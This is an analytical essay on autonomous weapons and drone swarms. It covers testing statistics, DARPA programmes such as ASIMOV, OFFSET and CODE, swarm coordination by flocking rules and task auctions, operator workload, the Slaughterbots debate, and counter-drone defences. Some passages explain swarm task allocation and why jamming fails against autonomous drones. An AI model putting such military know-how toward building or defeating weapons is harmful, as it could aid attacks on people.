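Software can learn to spot raised hands, but before it can learn to recognise surrender, someone must label thousands of ambiguous scenes as surrender or not. Those labels would be legal judgements, and experts may disagree about them. The 2 per cent error rate in the example above makes sense only if such a set of correct answers exists.

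At UN talks in 2026, a US official repeated the claim that AI makes force more accurate and added that human judgement in war is often flawed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. The point about human judgement is fair, since AI should be compared with real soldiers, who make mistakes. To test the claim about accuracy, researchers would need to have people and software judge the same scenes, including some where the right answer depends on how a person is behaving. None of the detection studies described here did this.

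### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a weapon passes 100 trials without attacking a civilian. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have turned up. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

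(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the failure rate, and a thousand give 0.3 per cent. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials. Testers would need to run a classifier on about 6,000 civilians without a wrong flag to show with 95 per cent confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000, the rate required in the town example.

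Those would have to be 6,000 separate cases. Six thousand images of one man crossing a square are closer to a single trial, because whatever fools the software in one image will probably fool it in the next. Test sets often break this condition. In one public copy of HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. On a set of thermal images, their own small detector found 32.7 per cent of people when training and test images came from the same recording blocks, but only 12.3 per cent when they came from different blocks. They call that comparison exploratory.

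The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Tests in clear desert air, however many, do not limit the failure rate in a smoky town. A software update can also change the failure rate, so a strict tester would restart the count after each one. Testing is good at exposing common failures and can put a ceiling on the rate of moderately rare ones, but it cannot establish a very low failure rate in an unfamiliar war.

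### Measuring ethical difficulty

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that it had awarded seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The contractors, which include Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, are to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military scenario is and whether an autonomous weapon is ready for it. DARPA says the programme builds neither weapons nor the software that runs them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible".

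Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month programme, which would end around late 2026 if it began with the contracts. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, sets out aims but no results.

*REBAR* is probably a product of the ASIMOV programme. It does not mention ASIMOV by name, but DARPA funded it, and several of its authors work for Kitware, one of the programme's seven contractors. *REBAR* divides five principles, such as "reliable" and "governable", into 135 things that a simulator can record, and gives each a difficulty rating from 0 to 100. For detecting a vehicle, the rating depends on daylight, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest of these conditions sets the rating for the whole scenario. A flight at 3,000 metres, five hours from solar noon, rates only 20 if there is almost no rain. This is meant to avoid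 giving a weapon credit for conditions it did not face, but these factors measure how hard it is to see, which is only part of what makes an attack ethically difficult.

A drone's score can rise when it fails a test. In a worked example, a drone passes every test in its first run and scores 30, the rating of the easiest test. In the second run it fails that test, which drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. The failure lowers a separate confidence figure from 100 to 66 per cent, but a commander who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

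Diller and colleagues then tried the method on a simulated quadcopter searching for military equipment such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 set-ups that varied the direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier scenarios. The team concluded that the drone should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. Tests of recognition accuracy would not reveal this error, because the drone recognised the bystanders but did not account for them when marking targets.

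This finding is useful, but the test was limited. Even if the drone had passed all 215 runs, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to about 1.4 per cent, and that limit would apply only to the simulator. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering. Users can also change the tables that turn conditions into difficulty ratings, so two weapons' scores are comparable only if the testers used the same tables for both.

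## How a swarm divides its work

The simulated quadcopter in *REBAR* searched alone. Drones in a group must also divide the search and avoid colliding. Swarm software commonly controls movement in one layer and assigns tasks in another.

### Flying as a group

Many flocking programs descend from a model that Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, published in 1987 to animate birds. Each of his simulated birds, or "boids", reacts only to its near neighbours and follows three rules:

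- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the neighbours' average speed and direction.
- Cohesion: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

Many times a second, the software works out which way each rule would push the drone and adds the results:

push = (w₁ × separation) + (w₂ × alignment) + (w₃ × cohesion)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each rule counts. Suppose a drone has one neighbour a metre to its left and the rest of the flock further off on the same side. Cohesion pushes it left and separation pushes it right. Designers make separation stronger at close range, so the drone moves right until the gap is safe.

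The flock needs no leader, and no drone has to track the positions of all the others. If one crashes, the rest close the gap because it is no longer among the neighbours they react to. These rules keep the flock together but do not assign each drone a room to search, and in a building cohesion could send all of them through the same door.

### Bidding for rooms

A swarm commonly assigns tasks by auction. Suppose three drones must search four rooms along a corridor, with doors 4, 10, 18 and 30 metres from the entrance. Each drone bids the number of metres it would have to fly, and the lowest bid wins.

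| Drone | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the entrance | 4 | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| B, 12 metres in | 8 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| C, 33 metres in | 29 | 23 | 15 | 3 |

The lowest bid in the table is B's 2 metres for Room 2, so B gets that room. From then on B bids the distance from Room 2, where it will be when it finishes. C wins Room 4 with a bid of 3, and A wins Room 1 with a bid of 4. That leaves Room 3, which is 14 metres from A's room, 8 from B's and 12 from C's. B wins that room too, so it will search Room 2 and then Room 3.

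The drones fly a total of 17 metres, and no other division of these rooms is shorter. An auction does not always find the shortest division, because it awards each room without taking later rooms into account. But it is fast and easy to repeat when something changes. If C breaks down on its way to Room 4, the software can offer the room again, and B will win it because it will be only 12 metres away after Room 3.

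*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a real system of this kind, which the arms company Northrop Grumman built for a DARPA programme on urban swarms. A central program breaks the operator's order into jobs and announces them to the robots. Each robot replies with a bid based on its distance from the job, its battery, the state of its hardware and a few other factors, and the program assigns the work. Robots can also hold such an auction among themselves, but the team preferred a central one because it made clear which robots would take which jobs and used less radio traffic.

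Some systems have no list of jobs. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the operator uses a touchscreen to draw where the rovers should gather, and each rover moves so that the group matches the drawing.

In an armed swarm, the jobs could include attacks. The auction would then assign drones to targets, but whether the swarm was autonomous would still depend on whether a person or the drones' own classifiers had put those targets on the list.

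### How much the drones must communicate

If every drone in a group of n has a link to every other, the number of links is n(n − 1)/2. For 250 drones, that is 250 × 249 / 2, or 31,125. If each drone has links to only six neighbours, there are 250 × 6 / 2, or 750. Doubling the swarm to 500 drones raises the fully linked total to 124,750 and the six-neighbour total to 1,500.

Messages spread more slowly when each drone has fewer links. Suppose the drones form a flat honeycomb pattern, each in contact with the six around it. A message from the middle needs nine relays to reach all 250, and one from the edge may need about 18 to reach the far side. At a tenth of a second per relay, 18 relays take 1.8 seconds, and a drone flying at 5 metres a second travels 9 metres in that time. This delay is tolerable for reporting that a room is empty but too long for avoiding a collision, so collision avoidance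 relies on near neighbours.

A swarm can need fewer transmissions than it has links, because one radio broadcast can reach many drones. If 250 drones each sent their position separately to the other 249 once a second, they would make 62,250 transmissions a second, but they would make only 250 if every drone could hear every broadcast. Taranta and colleagues found that the standard messaging software for their robots broke down beyond a few tens of vehicles. So many radios were transmitting at once that messages were lost and sent again, which added to the congestion. They had to write a replacement based on group broadcasts.

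### When links fail

Northrop Grumman's robots first communicated through fixed Wi-Fi stations, but concrete buildings left large areas without a signal. The team replaced the stations with a mesh network, in which each robot can pass on messages for the others. In one test, software from SoarTech stationed some ground robots as relays inside a building so that the rest could keep communicating as they searched.

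A mesh can still split in two if a relay fails. Each half can carry on with its share of the work, but without a record of what the other has finished, so some rooms may be searched twice and others not at all. A robot that goes silent may have crashed, or it may be working normally behind a wall. The Northrop Grumman display marked a robot as out of contact after seven seconds without a signal. If the software reassigns the robot's job too soon, two robots do the same work, and if it waits too long, the work may not get done. With armed drones, a second drone could arrive to attack a vehicle that the first had already destroyed, just as medics reached it.

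A lost link can also cut off an order to stop. The Northrop Grumman operator had a separate emergency channel that made every aircraft land at once. This was a sensible precaution, but the channel was also a radio link and could fail like the others.

### How one error becomes everyone's

Drones that share information can also spread mistakes. In the Northrop Grumman system, each robot reported what it detected to all the others, which stored the reports and could use them in later tasks, such as choosing a route around a threat. If one armed drone in a similar network mistook a shopkeeper for a fighter, every drone in contact would soon have the same false record.

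A swarm's shared record can look better supported than it is. If ten drones agree because they copied one sighting, the swarm still has only one observation. A second drone's view from another angle is more useful, as long as that drone classifies the person without using the first one's label. Even then, two drones with the same classifier may both mistake a farmer's spade for a weapon.

Navigation errors can spread through the auction. A drone whose estimated position has drifted may bid too low for a room that is far away. Worse, it may search Room 2 but report that it has finished Room 3, so no other drone will search Room 3. In a flock, a drone that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle also slows its neighbours, because they match its speed.

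Shared reports can also correct errors, so a swarm is not always less accurate than separate drones. But repeated tests of a single drone do not show how a large swarm will behave.

### Perdix and CODE

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The Department of Defense said in a press release that the drones made decisions collectively, flew in changing formations and showed "self-healing", meaning they adjusted when one dropped out. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office behind the test, said the drones had no leader and were not following synchronised programs. He also said people would always be in the loop in the Pentagon's future battle network.

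The test showed that cheap drones could survive ejection from a fast jet and then fly as a group. It is weaker evidence that they could divide work, because the announcement gives no success rate and does not describe any tasks the drones split among themselves.

CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, used far fewer aircraft for a harder job. DARPA (2016) wanted one person to command a team of drones as they searched for, identified and attacked targets. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports tests in which up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones stood in for strike aircraft. After a human commander gave them objectives, they lost GPS and their radio links for long periods but still found and engaged targets guarded by simulated air defences.

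The last demonstration of the CODE software took place in Arizona in February 2019, with six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those the software was meant for. According to DARPA (2019), before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operator would return to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the aircraft shared what they found and changed their plans together. The Navy took over the software after the demonstration.

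CODE is more relevant to human control than Perdix, though it used fewer aircraft. Some targets in the 2018 tests were "pop-up" targets, which were not in the pre-flight plan, and DARPA says the aircraft could pursue their mission "without live human direction". If a real strike aircraft chose and attacked such a target while out of contact, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon, and no commander could stop it.

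### OFFSET's robots in city blocks

Northrop Grumman built its system for OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that began in 2017. According to DARPA's *OFFSET*, the programme aimed to give small infantry units swarms of upwards of 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. Northrop Grumman led one team and Raytheon BBN the other, and both tested their robots in mock towns that the US military uses for training.

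The organisers put up printed square codes, similar to QR codes, to stand for hostile fighters, civilians, bombs and clues, so the robots did not have to recognise people or weapons. At Camp Shelby in Mississippi, the robots looked for coded items in and around buildings as part of a simulated urban raid, according to DARPA (2020). Short-range Bluetooth signals simulated weapons. OFFSET therefore tested coordination and left out most of the problem of identifying targets.

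In the final experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one Northrop Grumman operator controlled 174 real robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta and colleagues describe one run that began with the operator drawing areas and routes on a map and setting three timers. Three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the whole site. A minute later quadcopters started on three smaller areas, and a minute after that ground robots set off along two routes. The operator gave nine orders for this opening, each to a group of robots.

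Buildings were harder for the ground robots because errors in sensing and position kept them from moving precisely enough to go through doors. The Northrop Grumman team therefore mostly took part only in the opening reconnaissance and missed the later raid. The team also never ran 250 robots together in an official experiment, which Taranta and colleagues attribute to logistics rather than technology.

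Counts of OFFSET robots depend on which teams are included and whether simulated vehicles are counted. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives more than 300 for the two teams together. Oregon State University, which worked with Raytheon BBN, announced swarms of up to 250 vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) gives that team's maximum at Fort Campbell as 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots, plus up to 100 simulated vehicles. The team's total could therefore reach 250 only if simulated vehicles were included.

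### One operator, many robots

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can control with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 90 seconds, the operator can manage (90 + 10) / 10, or 10 robots. Earlier experiments cited by Taranta and colleagues found a practical limit of 8 to 12 robots.

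If an operator managed 174 robots one at a time, spending 10 seconds on each, every robot would have to work alone for almost 29 minutes between turns. The batteries of Raytheon BBN's drones lasted 10 to 20 minutes. OFFSET avoided this problem by letting the operator direct many robots with one order.

Adams and colleagues studied how demanding directing the swarm was for Raytheon BBN's two commanders. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Much of the mission followed a plan the team had written beforehand. The commander started each phase and added orders such as "survey this building", and software could pick the robots to carry them out.

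Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours, were above the overload threshold. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots.

The result supports a narrower claim. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. On the main days of data collection, they had roughly 80 to 90 real robots, plus enough simulated ones to bring the total above 100. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average from an earlier model for the visual part of the workload, even though the job was largely visual. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on the commanders' orders. Northrop Grumman's operator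 worked with a commander, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field officer and eight or nine support staff.

A low workload mainly shows that the commander could keep the swarm moving. OFFSET did not measure how many attack decisions one person can judge properly.

Losses and reinforcements may make a swarm harder to supervise. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of flocks simulated with Reynolds's model. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. They were less accurate when the flock had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. After a small reduction, they tended to report a higher workload than the new size would normally cause. The effects were modest and the task was artificial, but an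 operator whose swarm is losing drones in combat might not immediately find the smaller group easier to supervise.

### From Replicator to orchestrators

Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was mainly an effort to buy drones in large numbers. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Press reports after the August 2025 deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. Experts told Bajak that faster communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially if armed drones flew in swarms.

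Thousands of drones from different makers form a swarm only if they can work together. Early in 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into tasks for many uncrewed vehicles. This would add a new source of error before the auction, because if the software misunderstood an order, every vehicle would receive a correctly assigned job based on that mistake. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a new manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems.

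Ukraine has used swarm software in combat, but with far fewer drones than the hundreds of robots in OFFSET. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used a system from the local company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target, and the software coordinated the drones' attack.

A Chinese state electronics company flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, slightly more than Perdix. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University reported in *Science Robotics* that ten palm-sized drones had flown through a bamboo forest without GPS or an outside computer, sharing their planned paths to avoid collisions. For flight inside buildings, this result is more important than the 2017 flight. Early in 2026 Chinese state television claimed that one soldier could control more than 200 drones.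 The number alone does not show whether the drones divided tasks among themselves or followed prepared routes.

Press reports often call any large group of drones a swarm. In a light show, thousands of drones can form a moving dragon by following paths a computer calculated beforehand. Russia can launch hundreds of long-range drones at Ukraine in one night, each flying its own route. To tell such a group from a swarm, an observer would need to know whether another drone takes over a failed drone's task without an order from the ground.

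## The threat of drone swarms entering buildings

Stuart Russell warns that factories could make huge numbers of cheap, armed micro drones, each able to enter a building, recognise a person and kill them without a pilot. A few people could then attack thousands, even if the drones did not form a swarm. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh add in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* that the attackers could remain anonymous.

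### "Slaughterbots"

The scenario is best known from *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes that Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI, released in November 2017. The head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that uses face recognition to find its victim. He claims that $25 million worth of these drones could wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then use them against members of the US Congress. *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes the film's other victims as people in British lecture halls who had shared certain political posts.

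Russell explained his reasons to Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He was worried about scale. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps as often as needed. If a machine can decide to kill, Russell said, "you can have as much death as you want". A senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent software in the *Terminator* films, but he had never been concerned about that.

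The film premiered at a CCW meeting in Geneva, where the Russian ambassador told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. But many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the fictional sales pitch was real. The film's name is still in use, including in the Future of Life Institute's November 2026 statement on the UN talks, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

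Russell (2022) later described the likely end point as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He called them selective because attackers could choose victims by sex, age or ethnic group and leave the city standing, and scalable because a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. He came to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental attacks on civilians. Better recognition software would weaken that objection but make a deliberate massacre easier.

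Russell hoped to persuade governments by appealing to their self-interest. In 1966 American scientists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, convinced that they would make the country less secure. Russell made the same argument about small armed drones to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He said the major powers would be giving an advantage to rogue states and armed groups.

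### The exchange in *IEEE Spectrum*

Paul Scharre, who had helped shape the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, answered the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the opening, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film good propaganda but a failed argument for a ban.

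Scharre agreed that the basic technology existed. He disputed four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article opposing a ban, quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

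He called these assumptions questionable at best. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones breach walls to let the small ones in, but he replied that defenders could use several layers of protection. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons whatever states agreed. He added that a ban might not even cover the film's drones, because they were fairly good at attacking only their intended victims.

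Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces part of their reply. They argued that autonomy inescapably meant a small group could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of weapons. They also noted that the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition designed to attack people, was already in mass production.

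The claim about unlimited numbers is overstated. Removing the pilots removes one limit on the size of an attack, but someone still has to buy, store, charge, transport and launch the drones. Even the single operator of a swarm in DARPA's OFFSET programme needed a support crew. The Switchblade example is stronger, though it does not show that governments would build drones for massacres. Scharre's first assumption covers both whether governments would produce the drones and why, but Russell's argument depends only on whether they would produce them. An army could order drones for use against soldiers and later lose some to thieves or arms dealers.

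The two sides were closer on terrorism than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre thought nobody could stop terrorists from making crude autonomous drones. Russell told Crowder that attackers with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, since human pilots would be more effective for now. He thought autonomy matters once an attacker has tens of thousands of drones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone except a major army could get that many.

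Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the software would spread anyway, so a treaty should stop factories from mass-producing the weapons. The terrorist group ISIS could convert civilian drones, but he doubted that it could have built millions in secret. Without a treaty, he expected the drones to spread like AK-47 rifles, of which about 100 million are outside government hands. He compared such a treaty with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which suppliers must check who is ordering large quantities of certain chemicals. The comparison is useful, but drone parts have a much larger civilian market than most chemicals used in weapons.

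### Testing the assumptions

Drones are now mass-produced, much as Russell expected. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites an April 2025 Reuters report that President Putin said Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year. But most of these drones have remote pilots or follow set routes, and armies buy them for battlefield use. No government is publicly known to have stockpiled autonomous micro drones for use against civilians.

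The price has not fallen as far as Russell imagined. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the weapons could cost as little as a landmine, or about £6. A simple piloted attack drone in Ukraine costs roughly £300 and usually lacks the sensors and software to navigate a building on its own. A million drones would cost £6 million at Russell's price and £300 million at the Ukrainian one. A wealthy criminal group could afford £6 million, but £300 million is closer to a state's arms budget. Russell's figure is still a guess, although large factories could reduce the price.

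Short flight times also make an attack harder to organise than the film suggests. The small drones in OFFSET could fly only briefly, and a palm-sized drone has room for only a small battery. Attackers would have to bring their drones close to the target, which would give police and neighbours some chance of noticing them.

The recognition software needs to be more accurate for some attacks than for others. Attackers willing to kill anyone might need little more than ordinary software for detecting people. Finding one named person is much harder. If face recognition wrongly matches one person in 1,000, a search among 10,000 people will produce about ten wrong matches as well as, at best, the right one. Russell told Crowder that a weapon could be useful even if it were only 50 per cent reliable. That is plausible if an unreliable drone fails to attack, but if it attacks the wrong person, the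 weapon is no longer selective.

Manufacturers' claims do not establish how well this works, because an advertisement shows what a company wants to sell but gives no error rate. Russell told the Lords committee that the Turkish maker of the Kargu, a small attack drone, had originally advertised that it could use face recognition to strike people autonomously. The Turkish ambassador later denied that the drone had ever been autonomous.

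Poor radio reception indoors is a serious problem for a swarm but a smaller one for Russell's scenario, in which each drone searches for a victim alone. Such drones could keep working without a signal, but they could not share a map or information about which rooms were empty. They would still have to navigate an unfamiliar building, and drones have done this slowly and unreliably in published tests.

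In 2022 the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems presented the Lanius, a small loitering munition that it said could scout and map buildings by itself. The Lanius is much closer to the film's machine than anything DARPA showed in 2018, but a company's presentation does not establish how often the drone succeeds.

Armed groups have drones but, as far as is publicly known, no true swarms. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, found none and considered drone-to-drone coordination a significant technical obstacle for such groups. That judgement is now old, and software can spread quickly once someone has written it. Thousands of suitable aircraft are likely to remain harder to obtain than the software.

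### Attacks on buildings so far

No well-documented attack matches the film. These cases come closest, because they involved small armed drones used in or against buildings, bases or built-up areas:

| Place and date | What happened | Who was flying |
|---|---|---|
| Mosul, 2016–17 | ISIS carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month | People, by remote control |
| Syria, January 2018 | Thirteen drones attacked two Russian bases | Nobody; the drones followed GPS to a preset place |
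| Caracas, August 2018 | Two drones exploded near a parade attended by President Maduro, one of them after hitting a block of flats | People, according to a man who told CNN he had helped organise the attack |
| Beirut, August 2019 | An exploding drone damaged the media office of the armed group Hezbollah, which blamed Israel | Not publicly established |
| Baghdad, November 2021 | A drone hit the Iraqi prime minister's home | Not publicly established |
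| Ukraine, since 2022 | Both armies have flown drones through doors and windows to attack soldiers inside | Pilots watching through the drone's camera |

The Syrian attack shows that a weapon without a pilot is not necessarily autonomous. According to War on the Rocks, preprogrammed GPS guided the drones to a target people had chosen in advance, so the drones did not have to recognise anything when they arrived. Russia claimed to have stopped every drone without injuries, while the Free Alawite Movement, which claimed responsibility, said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth about $400 million. Kallenborn could not confirm the launcher's loss. These conflicting claims are poor evidence of how much damage a larger attack would do.

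Defences had some effect in two of the other cases. Venezuela's interior minister said jamming had disoriented one of the drones in Caracas. Iraqi officials said guards had shot down two of the three drones sent to the prime minister's home, but the third got through and wounded several of his guards. Stopping most of the drones may be enough to protect a base but not an official, since a single drone can kill a person.

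Pilots in Ukraine have shown that small drones can enter buildings and kill people inside. But each drone normally needs its own crew, so the attacks do not scale up in the way Russell fears. The best-known combat use of a swarm did not involve this kind of strike either. *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) reports that the swarm Israel used in May 2021 located Hamas fighters and passed their positions to missile units on the ground, which attacked them.

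### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, has made the most detailed case that some swarms are weapons of mass destruction. He applies the term only to swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, meaning they move and choose targets by themselves. He compares these swarms with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in three respects.

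*Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a recorded talk by Kallenborn, compares the potential of drone swarms with that of chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear ones. He argues that a swarm can in principle be made large enough to pass any threshold for mass casualties, although he accepts that swarms are less lethal than these traditional weapons. He also argues that current software cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, but if people choose the targets, he considers a swarm morally no different from other long-range weapons. Swarms differ from the traditional weapons in how they kill, because they use ordinary munitions and leave no radiation or disease. Kallenborn considers the similarities in scale and indiscriminate harm sufficient to class swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

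The argument from size is weak on its own. His example is a swarm of 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles, but 10,000 crewed bombers would also pass any threshold. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US military academy, he uses Intel's flight of 2,018 drones in 2018 as evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge. Flying many drones along prepared paths does not show that they can coordinate an attack. Russell's version is better because it is based on how few people an attack would require. A few people can kill thousands with a nuclear weapon, and autonomous drones might one day let them do the same, whereas thousands of bombers need thousands of crew.

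Kallenborn thinks these swarms are dangerous because they cannot choose the right people to attack, while Russell fears that they will be able to pick out members of a particular group. Both could be right, since software might learn to sort people roughly by appearance and still be unable to tell whether someone is surrendering. But most weapons of mass destruction do not kill selectively, so Russell's strongest reason for fearing the drones is partly a reason to classify them separately from those weapons.

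Viveros Álvarez, a legal adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court and a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues that any swarm of thousands would be inherently indiscriminate because its operator could not control so many drones. If one drone mistook a school bus for a target, it could lead the rest to attack other buses. Shared errors are a real danger, but a large swarm sent against warships far from civilian shipping might hit only warships, so size alone does not make a weapon indiscriminate. She also argues that using such a swarm in peacetime would meet the conditions for a crime against humanity. By her own account, that crime requires an attack directed against civilians, so the type of weapon alone cannot establish it.

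In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus responds to Russell's BBC Reith Lectures. He accepts that there may be a case for banning small autonomous weapons aimed at people, but doubts that they are comparable with weapons of mass destruction or landmines. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, takes the opposite view, arguing that armed forces and arms companies play down the danger by presenting autonomous weapons as precise and clean. Leveringhaus is right about the drones now known to exist, since none has killed as many people as a weapon of mass destruction could. His doubt is less convincing about future drones if they become cheaper and better at recognising targets.

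Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have some legal effect. Two treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit without defining the term, so the bans could apply to swarms. But neither treaty would protect people in buildings. The Modern War Institute also lists more relevant measures, such as export controls and penalties for states that use swarms, which governments could adopt without changing the definition of weapons of mass destruction.

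Using the term "WMD" more widely could also make wars easier to justify. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent did if its government used chemical weapons on its own people. Kallenborn takes this as evidence that people react to chemical weapons themselves and not just to the broader term. Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* acknowledges that many people cannot separate the term from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A government that wanted a war could misuse a claim about swarms in much the same way, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the enemy's drones were fully autonomous.

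### Defences and their costs

Russell told Crowder in 2017 that he knew of no effective defence against very large swarms, though he had no access to classified work. Several types of defence now exist, and their costs vary widely. The prices below are approximate public figures, and the per-shot prices exclude equipment and crew.

| Defence | Approximate cost | What changes if nobody is steering the drone |
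|---|---|---|
| Detection by radar, camera, microphone or radio receiver | From thousands of dollars for a simple sensor to millions for a large radar | A radio receiver may have no control signal to detect; the other sensors still work |
| Jamming | Tens of thousands of dollars for a hand-held jammer, almost nothing per use | Cutting the control link has little effect |
| Interceptors | A few thousand dollars for a Ukrainian interceptor drone, about $100,000 for a small American missile | They still work, but each usually stops only one drone |
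| Lasers | About £10 a shot for Britain's DragonFire | They still work, one drone at a time |
| Microwaves | About 10p a shot for a British system; the US Army paid $66 million for four prototypes of another | They still work and can stop several drones at once |
| Nets, screens and closed windows | Low for each opening, high for a whole city | Nothing |

Jamming is otherwise among the cheapest ways to stop a drone, but it is the defence that autonomy makes least effective. A piloted drone that loses its link may land, hover or crash, but an autonomous one can continue. Jammers can also block GPS, though a drone that navigates with its camera may not need it. Kallenborn points out in a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, that swarms are vulnerable to "information countermeasures", such as attacks on the messages they exchange. Drones that work separately do not have that weakness.

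Interceptor missiles can cost far more than the drones they destroy. If a defender fires one $100,000 missile at each of 1,000 $500 drones, the missiles cost $100 million and the drones $500,000. Interceptor drones narrow the gap considerably, but the defender still needs enough of them in the right place. The percentage of drones stopped can also be misleading, because the number that get through depends on the size of the swarm. A defence that stops 95 per cent lets through one drone in a swarm of 20, but 50 in a swarm of 1,000.

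Microwave weapons are more promising against large groups because one pulse can damage the electronics of many drones. The American company Epirus said its Leonidas system stopped 49 drones at once in a 2025 demonstration, but this was a prepared test and the company reported the result itself. The weapons have a limited range, and using them in a city could damage other electronics.

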